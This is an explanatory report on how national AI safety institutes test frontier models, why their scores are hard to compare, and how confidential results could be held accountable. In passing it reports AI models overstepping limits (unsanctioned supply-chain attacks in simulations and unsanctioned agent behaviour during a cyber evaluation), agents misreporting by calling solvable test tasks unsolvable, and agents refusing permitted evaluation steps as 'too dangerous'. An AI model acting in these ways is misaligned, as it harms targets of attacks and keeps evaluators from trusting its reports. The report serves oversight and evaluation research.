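# Government AI safety evaluations: why they are hard to standardise, and whether confidential results can be publicly accountable

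## What a government AI evaluation is, and what standardisation and accountability would require

A government AI safety evaluation is a test that a public body runs on an advanced AI model to learn whether the model could cause serious harm or help a person cause it. It consists of a defined set of tasks or probes and a rule for scoring the outcome. Most evaluate frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The evaluations cover help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, systems that act with little human oversight, and safeguards such as refusal training and filters, which should stop a model from giving harmful help.

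The United Kingdom created the first state body for this work in November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Several other countries and the European Union also have institutes, with differing powers and tools. *Our First Year*, by UK AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reports that the institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024.

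Each institute picks its own tasks, software and settings, so the British and American institutes' scores for the same model may not measure the same thing. The institutes also keep much of their work confidential, so outsiders have little means of checking it. Both problems arise in the ordinary steps of a test.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and an institute wants to know whether the model would help an inexperienced attacker break into a company's network. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes how it would test this in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). Practice has changed since then, but evaluators still have to make the same decisions.

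The institute must first obtain the model. UK AISI is not a regulator, and it tests unreleased models by arrangement with their developers. Ordinary customer access is not enough. UK AISI asks for a "helpful-only" version of the model alongside the planned public version, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tuning access (the ability to train the model further), and technical discussions with the developer's own testers. Without these, an institute may measure how readily a model refuses rather than what it can do.

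Evaluators can also lose access for reasons unrelated to testing. In October 2026 a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, reported, citing the Telegraph, that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release, and had since reversed the decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* added that the request led Anthropic to stop UK officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. Both stories rely on the Telegraph, and neither the companies nor Trump's spokespersons had responded when Reuters published.

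Evaluators next choose the risk question. UK AISI tries to start from a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to real harm. If the worry is a novice attacker, the test prompts should read like a novice's, and evaluators may take them from recordings of real novices. The choice of question matters because the same model can produce reassuring results on some questions and alarming results on others. Evaluators can test a model's capability (whether it can carry out an attack), its safeguards (how much effort it takes to get past its refusals) or its behaviour (whether it attacks systems that nobody asked it to attack). UK AISI examined behaviour in September 2026 and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

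The evaluators then choose tasks. To test cyber skills, UK AISI relies heavily on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a marker hidden in a target computer system. Designers can make these exercises as long or as hard as they like, and a computer can score them automatically. But the exercises are stand-ins for the harmful act, so someone has to show that they have good construct validity (the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure). UK AISI also found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about performance in the others. Other methods include sets of written questions, red teaming (in which experts probe the model at length), and human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who only have existing tools such as internet search.

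A recent chemistry benchmark shows why evaluators withhold their test questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American centre in 2026. The questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly; the best scored roughly 67%. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that his team withheld the data because models "overfit" to widely circulated tests. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and a correct answer may then show only that the model memorised it. Withholding the questions guards against this, but other institutes cannot repeat the test without access to them.

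With tasks in hand, the evaluators build a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. They adjust prompts and settings until they believe the test shows the capability it is meant to measure, a process known as elicitation. UK AISI does this on separate practice tasks, since tuning on the test tasks themselves would inflate the score. It also has to fix a budget of time, staff and computing power. The 2024 scheme had three tiers:

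- Light: automated tests that take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- Standard: one to two weeks of testing, with manual elicitation, new attack strategies and some expert probing.
- Elevated: several weeks, with full expert red teaming and sometimes a human uplift study.

A worrying result at one tier triggers the next. UK AISI treated it as an open question whether the lighter tests would miss dangers that the heavier ones catch. Two institutes with different deadlines could also stop at different tiers on the same model.

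Running the test is itself a security problem, because evaluators give a capable system tools and a reason to attack something. The AI Security Institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during a routine cyber evaluation, and on 1 October 2026 it described changes to its testing security and the work that remained. It has also released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

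Scoring is simple when the model either finds the flag or does not, but harder when answers are open-ended. For those, experts write a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain, and an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) applies it. UK AISI calibrates the judge against scores from human experts. Partial credit also helps. If a model fails a ten-step attack but completes six of the steps, an institute will want to know that it got further than last year's model.

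To interpret a score, evaluators need to compare it with a baseline or a capability threshold. A baseline is how experts, novices or earlier models did on the same tasks, and a capability threshold is a level of ability that should trigger some action to reduce the risk. In 2024, UK AISI said that it aimed to define in advance which results would count as above each threshold, and that evaluators and companies still lacked a shared framework. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts models' average success on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The comparison with earlier models shows a clear trend, but a minister would need a threshold to judge whether 50% is too high.

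UK AISI writes much of its report before it starts testing the model. This "preregistration" sets out the tasks, the scoring and the kind of headline claim to expect, which saves time when a release is close and makes it harder to adjust the method to fit the result. It leaves the final prompts and settings open because they depend on the model, so even in a carefully planned evaluation, evaluators make some decisions late and under time pressure.

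### Who reads the result

The finished result has four possible readers, and they need different things from it.

The developer can use the evaluation result to repair weak safeguards before release, but it does not receive all the information. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, said it kept details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and *Early lessons* describes an unfinished effort to decide how to tell developers about findings that involve national security. Other parts of government use the result to prepare for new threats and decide whether to intervene. They may be able to combine it with secret intelligence about who would misuse the model.

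An institute that wants to repeat another's test or compare scores needs the exact tasks and settings, but a developer could use the same details to train for the test. The public sees the least of this information. For example, UK AISI committed in 2024 to publishing a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security material.

None of the four receives a verdict that the model is safe. Ilott and Leung wrote that the tests "are not 'government safety certificates'", and the AI Safety Institute said it was not responsible for any developer's decision to release a model.

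### The Network, and three levels of standardisation

The institutes compare methods mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which grew out of a statement of intent at the Seoul summit of May 2024. It launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, France and the European Union, represented by the European Commission (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Mission Statement*, 2024). The United States was the first chair (ANSI, *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners*, 2024). In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the name and the UK became coordinator (British government,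 *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The Network can issue technical guidance, and it completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, but it has no regulatory power over developers or its own members.

Governments have good reason to want common standards. Frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). But "standardisation" can mean at least three things, each more demanding than the last.

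The most modest form of standardisation is a common method, in which institutes agree on a written procedure for choosing tasks, eliciting capability, scoring and reporting. The Network has made some progress towards this but has left room for choice. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the AI Security Institute in February 2026, accepts tests of a model's best possible performance and tests of its performance in expected real-world use, depending on the purpose. Two institutes could therefore follow its advice and publish quite different numbers.

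For results to be comparable, two institutes testing the same model should get scores that agree within a known margin, so that a gap between two models' scores reflects the models and not the laboratories. This requires a common method that fixes every setting that affects the score. It also requires different teams to test the same model repeatedly, because only those tests can show how large the margin is. Some of the margin is due to chance. If two institutes each drew 600 fresh questions from one large pool, and a model could answer half of the pool, their scores would still differ by up to nearly six percentage points in 95 comparisons out of 100. A larger difference would need another explanation. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agreement on method "should enhance comparability". That is a reasonable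 expectation, but joint tests have to confirm it.

Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one authority accepts another's test result without repeating the test. It would spare developers and institutes much duplicate work. It depends on comparable results, since a government that relies on a foreign score needs to know roughly what its own institute would have found. It also depends on confidence in the other institute's competence and independence, and on some agreement about which scores should lead to which actions, neither of which measurement can supply. Recognition is harder still if an institute never certifies a model as safe, because a foreign government then has a measurement to rely on but no approval to recognise.

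Institutes could reach all three levels without publishing anything, by exchanging tasks and results among themselves, but the public would then be no better able to judge their work.

### Three questions about accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is specific enough for researchers to look for, whereas in everyday political speech the word covers almost anything good in government. The later *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into much the same steps. For an institute that tests AI models, the definition comes down to who may question the institute, what evidence they see, and what consequences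 can follow.

The forum must be a specific person or body. Bovens lists elected representatives, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional bodies, and interest groups or other stakeholders, and notes that each applies its own standards. UK AISI is part of a government department, so its officials answer to a minister, who answers to Parliament. The actor must also feel obliged to respond to the forum, so an institute that simply chooses whom to brief and when does not meet this condition.

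Evidence can range from a single sentence ("we tested the model before release") to the full record of tasks, settings and transcripts. The forum needs to see enough of it to challenge the account. A committee that receives only the headline finding cannot ask whether the elicitation was too weak or whether the institute ran out of time.

Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability, because without it the actor is only supplying information. The consequence need not be a formal penalty, and a body other than the forum may impose it. Audit offices, for example, usually cannot enforce their recommendations, so they expose a failing and parliament applies the pressure. For an institute, the consequence might be a corrected finding, a changed mandate or a smaller budget.

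Accountability also requires establishing whose conduct is in question, a difficulty Bovens calls "the problem of many hands". If a model that an institute has tested later causes serious damage, the developer has to account for releasing it, the institute for the quality of its test, and ministers for what they did with any warning, so a consequence for the developer does not make the institute accountable.

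Publication can help with all of this by giving legislators, journalists and rival experts findings to examine. Bovens counts open government among the prerequisites of accountability, but says transparency is not enough because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives transparency, public understanding and responsible debate as the reasons for publishing UK AISI's findings. Those are good reasons, but publishing the findings obliges nobody to answer questions about them. The commitments announced in Paris in November 2026 have a similar gap. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory, but the French presidency's communiqué specified no sanctions.

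An unpublished evaluation could also meet Bovens's definition of accountability if a committee with security clearance read it in full, questioned the people who ran it, and had the power to act on what it learned. The public, unable to inspect the evidence, would have to rely on the committee's competence and independence.

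## How the institutes differ in mandate, criteria, tools and access

To question an institute about a test, people first need to know what its government set it up to do and what it could demand to see. The EU AI Office enforces a law, while UK AISI and US CAISI test models without regulatory powers. The Canadian institute mostly funds and runs research. The table compares eight bodies on both points.

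| Institute | Legal basis | Risks or subjects tested | Software and resources | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Part of government, no statute of its own | Cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, loss of control, safeguards | Inspect; roughly $80–90 million a year | Voluntary |
| US CAISI (now CAISSI) | Centre within the Commerce Department, no statute of its own | Cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models | Dioptra, a test platform from its parent institute; $10 million a year plus a loan | Voluntary agreements |
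| EU AI Office | AI Act of 2024 | Systemic risks, including weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control and manipulation | Contractors' tests, with a tender of about €9 million; more than 125 staff across the whole office | Compellable since August 2026 |
| Singapore | University centre that the government designated in 2024 | Languages, cultural bias, failures of finished applications | Moonshot, from a sister agency; S$50 million for the host centre from 2022 | Voluntary |
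| Japan | Hosted by a government IT agency, no statute of its own | Ten broad areas, including fairness, privacy and robustness | Its own open-source test tool; about 30 staff in 2025 | Voluntary |
| South Korea | AI framework act, in force since January 2026 | Misuse, loss of control, technical limits of models | At least 30 staff planned at launch | Voluntary for the institute; the ministry can demand safety documents |
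| Canada | Office within the industry department, no statute of its own | Synthetic content, dangerous systems, weak human oversight | Research partners' tools; C$50 million over five years | Voluntary |
| France | Partnership of four existing public bodies, no separate legal entity | National-security risks, reliability of AI systems | Members' own tools and staff | Voluntary |

The British budget in the table is an estimate from two comparisons with American funding. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts American funding at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year government loan, and reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three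 times the staff.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to the institutes and draws on existing research organisations. India's IT ministry announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a hub that shares out research among universities and other partners.

An institute's founding documents and press releases are better evidence of its remit than of its practice. According to these documents, the British and American institutes do much the same pre-release testing. Yet Transformer found that the system cards (developers' published reports on their models) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered but none from US CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have passed its findings to officials who kept them secret, and its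 mandate is consistent with either explanation.

### Different mandates lead to different tests

The American centre bases its criteria on national security. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes the centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Experts from across government can join the evaluations, partly through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The agreements are also meant to inform the government about "the state of international AI competition". A test with that purpose may measure whether a Chinese model has caught up with an American one, which doesn't show whether either is dangerous.

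UK AISI also covers weapons and cyber-attacks but gives more attention to models that act against their operators' wishes. In a 2025 letter to Parliament about the institute, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. A minister confirmed that the institute researches loss of control in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

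In the EU, the criteria come from legislation. The AI Act applies special duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that arises from the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Three of the four are similar to risks that the UK institute studies. But the AI Office also has to assess whether the developer has met its legal duties, so it could find fault with a careless developer even if the model's capabilities are modest.

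Singapore focuses more on the finished application. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with the bank's instructions, documents and filters, and any of these can fail. Singapore's draft testing guide of 2025 covered four risks in such products: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts designed to defeat the safeguards. Singapore has also organised red teaming in Asian languages, because a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply in another language.

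Japan's institute has the broadest criteria. Its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024) lists ten perspectives, including fairness, privacy, explainability, data quality and protection against misinformation. The first, control of toxic output, covers information useful for terrorism or crime. A good result against the Japanese guide therefore does not show whether a model could carry out a long cyber-attack, while British cyber tests do not measure fairness.

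The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute combines several of these concerns in its mandate, listing impersonation and fraud through synthetic content alongside systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister, the institute has one stream that funds outside researchers and another that runs government projects. The government stream had started 13 projects, on subjects from deepfake detection to the risks of autonomous agents. Canada also contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to multilingual tests that Singapore and the UK led.

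Because of these differences, institutes in different countries can mean different things by "safe". Suppose a model is poor at hacking but often reveals customers' personal data when someone writes to it in Tamil. UK AISI's cyber team could reasonably report low concern while testers in Singapore report a serious fault. Both findings would be right, and better measurement would not reconcile them, because the two teams are testing for different things.

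### What Inspect and Moonshot do

Two free, open-source programs give the institutes some tools in common. One is Inspect, a Python framework that UK AISI released in May 2024. An Inspect evaluation has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a solver that controls how the model attempts them, and a scorer that marks the results. The solver may send the model a single question or run an agent that writes code and uses tools over many steps. Inspect can connect to models from different companies, run an agent's commands in an isolated environment, and save a log of each attempt for evaluators to review.

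Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, which the authority set up, released Moonshot in the same month. Moonshot's basic unit is a "recipe", which combines a dataset, a prompt template and a metric, and can include a grading scale. Several recipes make up a "cookbook", for example one on a particular language or industry. Moonshot also has red-teaming tools and a web interface, so a company can test its own chatbot without writing much code.

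Sharing either program saves work and makes tests easier to repeat. An institute that receives another's Inspect task can run the same code instead of rebuilding the test from a written description. But the user still chooses the dataset, the number of attempts, the model's tools and the marking rule. Two institutes could run the same hacking exercise in Inspect, one giving the agent 20 steps and the other 200, and report very different success rates.

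The joint exercises used both programs, but neither supplies an agreed capability threshold, so even identical scores would leave the criteria unsettled. In Moonshot, a recipe's author can assign a grade to each range of scores, which makes the result look more like a verdict, but the author still decides where each grade begins. To share criteria, governments would have to agree on which harms matter and how much capability is too much.

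### What each kind of access allows an evaluator to conclude

An institute also needs a suitable version of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels, according to how much of the model's workings an evaluator can reach.

With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes together with the model's written reasoning. If the model produces working instructions for an attack, the evaluators have shown that it can. They learn much less when it doesn't, because the model may lack the skill, it may have refused, or they may have used the wrong prompt.

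UK AISI requests access to models with their safeguards off, alongside the public version. This largely rules out refusal as the reason a model fails a task. Charnock and colleagues still class it as black-box access because evaluators see only inputs and outputs. Evaluators can use a safeguards-off model to learn what an attacker would gain by defeating the safeguards, but they need the protected version to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat. According to NIST, developers frequently give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards.

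With grey-box access, evaluators can work with part of a model's internals. They may fine-tune the model on their own data, or see log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Log-probabilities let evaluators estimate the chance of some rare answers directly. This matters because if a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100 attempts, an evaluator who samples 100 answers has a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous ones, whereas an attacker can keep trying. Fine-tuning tests whether a small amount of extra training brings out an ability that ordinary prompts miss. If the model still doesn't show the ability after fine-tuning, that is better evidence that the ability is absent than a failure with prompts alone.

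White-box access, the fullest kind of internal access, lets evaluators see a model's activations (the numbers passing through its network) and its gradients, which show how changing those numbers would change the output. Evaluators can also alter the model's internal state and search for behaviour that no prompt has revealed, including signs that the model is concealing something. Charnock and colleagues conclude that white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations. It also carries the greatest security risk, because a dishonest or careless evaluator could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

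White-box methods give evaluators more ways to find a fault and let them rule out more explanations for a negative result. But evaluators still have to choose where to look, so more access does not prove that a model is safe.

Evaluations also depend on how much information and time the evaluator has. An evaluator that sees the developer's internal results can check whether they conflict with its own. METR, a non-profit evaluator, once received only an attestation from OpenAI that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings, which was useful but did not give METR access to the underlying record. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. UK AISI and another external evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can repair failed tests and try new methods, but the developer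 may change the model in the meantime, and the evaluators could end up reporting on a version that is never released.

Signatories to the Code are asked to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the Code leaves largely undefined. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from black-box with minimal information to white-box with comprehensive information. Regulators have not adopted the scale, but using it would at least require evaluators to state what access they had. A finding of no dangerous capability is stronger evidence after a month with the model's internals than after five days of prompting.

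### Who can insist on access

Among the eight bodies, the EU AI Office has the clearest power to demand access to a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can do this if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

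A weakness of that power is that the Commission may only be able to compel an evaluation once people are already using the model, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. UK AISI cannot compel anything, but it often sees models before release. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

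American testing is also voluntary. MeriTalk reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to submit advanced models up to 30 days before they release them to other partners. Later that month, the House Science Committee approved a bill to give US CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not require developers to submit models for testing.

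Companies can face considerable pressure to take "voluntary" tests. Even if the US government cannot order a company to take a test, it can restrict the company's exports, as it did in June 2026.

### The June 2026 restriction on foreign access

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, it followed a US company's warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The department relied on export-control law and made the new claim that giving someone access to a model counts as an export. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

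The government eased the order on 26 June, when it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", the first of whom were American organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access.

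The restriction affected public bodies abroad. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The article also criticises the wider policy for limiting the access of non-US safety institutes. UK AISI was in a better position. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that it had tested both models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It is unclear whether the institute lost access during the following two weeks, but the order's terms covered its foreign staff. Its pre-release tests also could not have assessed safeguards that Anthropic changed afterwards.

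If the order had come two months later, one government might have demanded access from Anthropic while another banned the company from granting it. A future order could create that conflict for any American developer that sells in Europe. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that even without a ban on the model itself, a test for weapons or cyber capabilities could release export-controlled information to whoever runs it. Foreign evaluators face this problem because the test is meant to elicit such information.

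Access became uncertain again in September, when Mythos 5.1 became the first Anthropic model that UK AISI could not test before release. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The same article, citing Politico, says the Office of the National Cyber Director later asked for American officials to test new OpenAI and Anthropic models before foreign partners saw them. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so its access differed between two American developers in the same month.

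*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the White House's reversal in October followed lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The reversal also covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind, though UK AISI still has no legal right to see any developer's next model.

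## Why two competent evaluators can get different scores for the same model

Even if UK AISI and US CAISI had equal access to the same model and both wanted to measure its hacking skill, they could reasonably make different choices at every step, from the first prompt to the final marking. Each of these choices can change the score.

### What a score stands for

Nobody can observe hacking skill directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the social science term "construct" for such a quantity, and contrasts it with height, which anyone can measure with a tape. A test score is only an indicator of the construct. It reflects some of the skill, but also the quirks of the chosen tasks and some random error.

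Researchers can check construct validity by comparing tests. If several tests all measure hacking, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). The hacking tests should also agree more closely with one another than with tests of, say, chemistry (discriminant validity). Researchers still have no settled way of doing these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, calls for better standards for establishing construct validity.

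*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity in tests of agents. A test has task validity if a model can complete the task if and only if it has the relevant skill. It has outcome validity if the marking scheme records a success if and only if the model has completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

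The airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and counts an empty reply to them as a success. An agent that did nothing scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Two evaluators could run this test carefully and get identical scores without learning much about how well a model handles bookings. Institutes therefore need valid tests as well as agreement between evaluators.

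Whether a score is valid also depends on what the evaluator claims it shows. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that stops a hacking agent early to save computing power. The score may be accurate for that computing budget but misleading about what the model could do with a larger one.

### Versions, servers and safeguards

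A model's name can cover several versions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave UK AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. An institute that tested only the older version would have reported on a weaker model under the same name.

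Even a single version of a model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task. Where they could, they set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to zero, but the results still varied. One cause is that rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, and that order can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so some of their variation may come from chance in the choice of words.

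Safeguards can have a larger effect, because a marking scheme that looks only for the right answer counts a refusal as a failure. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), from UK AISI, US CAISI and other organisations, give an example in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide to reading test transcripts. They ran models ten times on each of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks and got unexpectedly low scores. When they read the transcripts, they found that some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.

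A search for words such as "sorry" missed some of these refusals, so the team had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from an earnest attempt to persistent refusal. Some agents abandoned the task by claiming it was unsolvable, and the team had to rewrite one of its definitions to catch them. An evaluator who skipped these checks would have reported the low scores as a lack of skill.

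### Prompts, tools and budgets

Elicitation starts with the wording of the prompt. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to reword each task's instructions in five ways without changing the meaning. Success rates fell for some models and held steady for others. Many models coped better with simulated technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond, than with reworded instructions. Two institutes that write their own prompts, perhaps in different languages, could therefore get different scores even if their evaluations were otherwise identical.

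The scaffold determines what the model can do with its answer. An agent without the right software may fail a task it could otherwise complete. Kirgis and colleagues cite studies in which adding missing tools often improved performance by more than 10%. Prompts and scaffolds can also contain conflicting instructions, for example when the test requires the agent to abstain if unsure and the scaffold requires it always to answer.

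Evaluators must also limit how long the model may work. They usually set the limit in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, gave six models much higher limits than is usual in published tests. The models could submit more than one answer, and all used the same scaffold.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
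|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models. On a separate set of capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores were lower bounds. Newer models usually made better use of the extra tokens. An institute with a small budget may therefore underestimate both old and new models, as well as the gap between them.

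Scores also depend on whether the model gets feedback on its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 points when the scaffold told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it did not. An attacker trying to break into a computer can often see whether an attempt has worked, so feedback is realistic in some cyber tests. It is less realistic in tests of laboratory instructions when the person following them could not check whether they were right.

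### Task samples and repeated attempts

Chance differences between sets of tasks matter more when a test is short. The margin due to chance is nearly six percentage points between two sets of 600 questions, but about 22 points between two sets of 40 tasks. Using the same 40 tasks removes this source of disagreement, but any faults in those tasks then affect both institutes' scores. For example, earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in the airline section of τ-bench. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, accuracy rose significantly across the board.

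The number of attempts can change a score even more. Let *p* be the chance that a model completes a task in one attempt. If attempts are independent, it fails all *k* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success, written pass@k, is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Two evaluators can report different scores for the same model because they count success differently. If a model has a 30% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt at a task, its chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.70^5, or about 83%. An evaluator who cares about reliability might instead measure how often all five attempts succeed, which is 0.30^5, or about 0.2%.

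Whether an institute should report pass@k or the single-attempt success rate depends on the threat. A criminal who can attack a thousand companies needs only one success, so pass@k is informative. If a first failure would alert the target, the single-attempt rate is closer to the real risk.

The formula can give the wrong score when *p* is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model always completes 30% of the tasks and never completes the rest. It scores 30% whether it gets one attempt or five, because repetition doesn't help with tasks it can never complete. Real test sets fall somewhere between this case and one where the model has the same 30% chance on every task, so an institute can't reliably convert another's single-attempt average into a five-attempt score without the results for each task.

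The formula also assumes that each attempt gets the same resources. McFadyen and colleagues held the total number of tokens fixed and compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones. Using ten attempts raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the average gain was under three points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts because each was too short to finish the harder problems.

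### Judges that make different mistakes

When an LLM judge marks the answers, its errors enter the score. Let *p* now be the true share of correct answers. The judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the pass rate that an evaluator should expect to see:

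observed pass rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts correct answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts wrong answers that it accepts. In an invented example, a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and two institutes mark the same answers with different judges.

- The first institute's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. It reports 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 48%.
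- The second institute's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It reports 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 35%.

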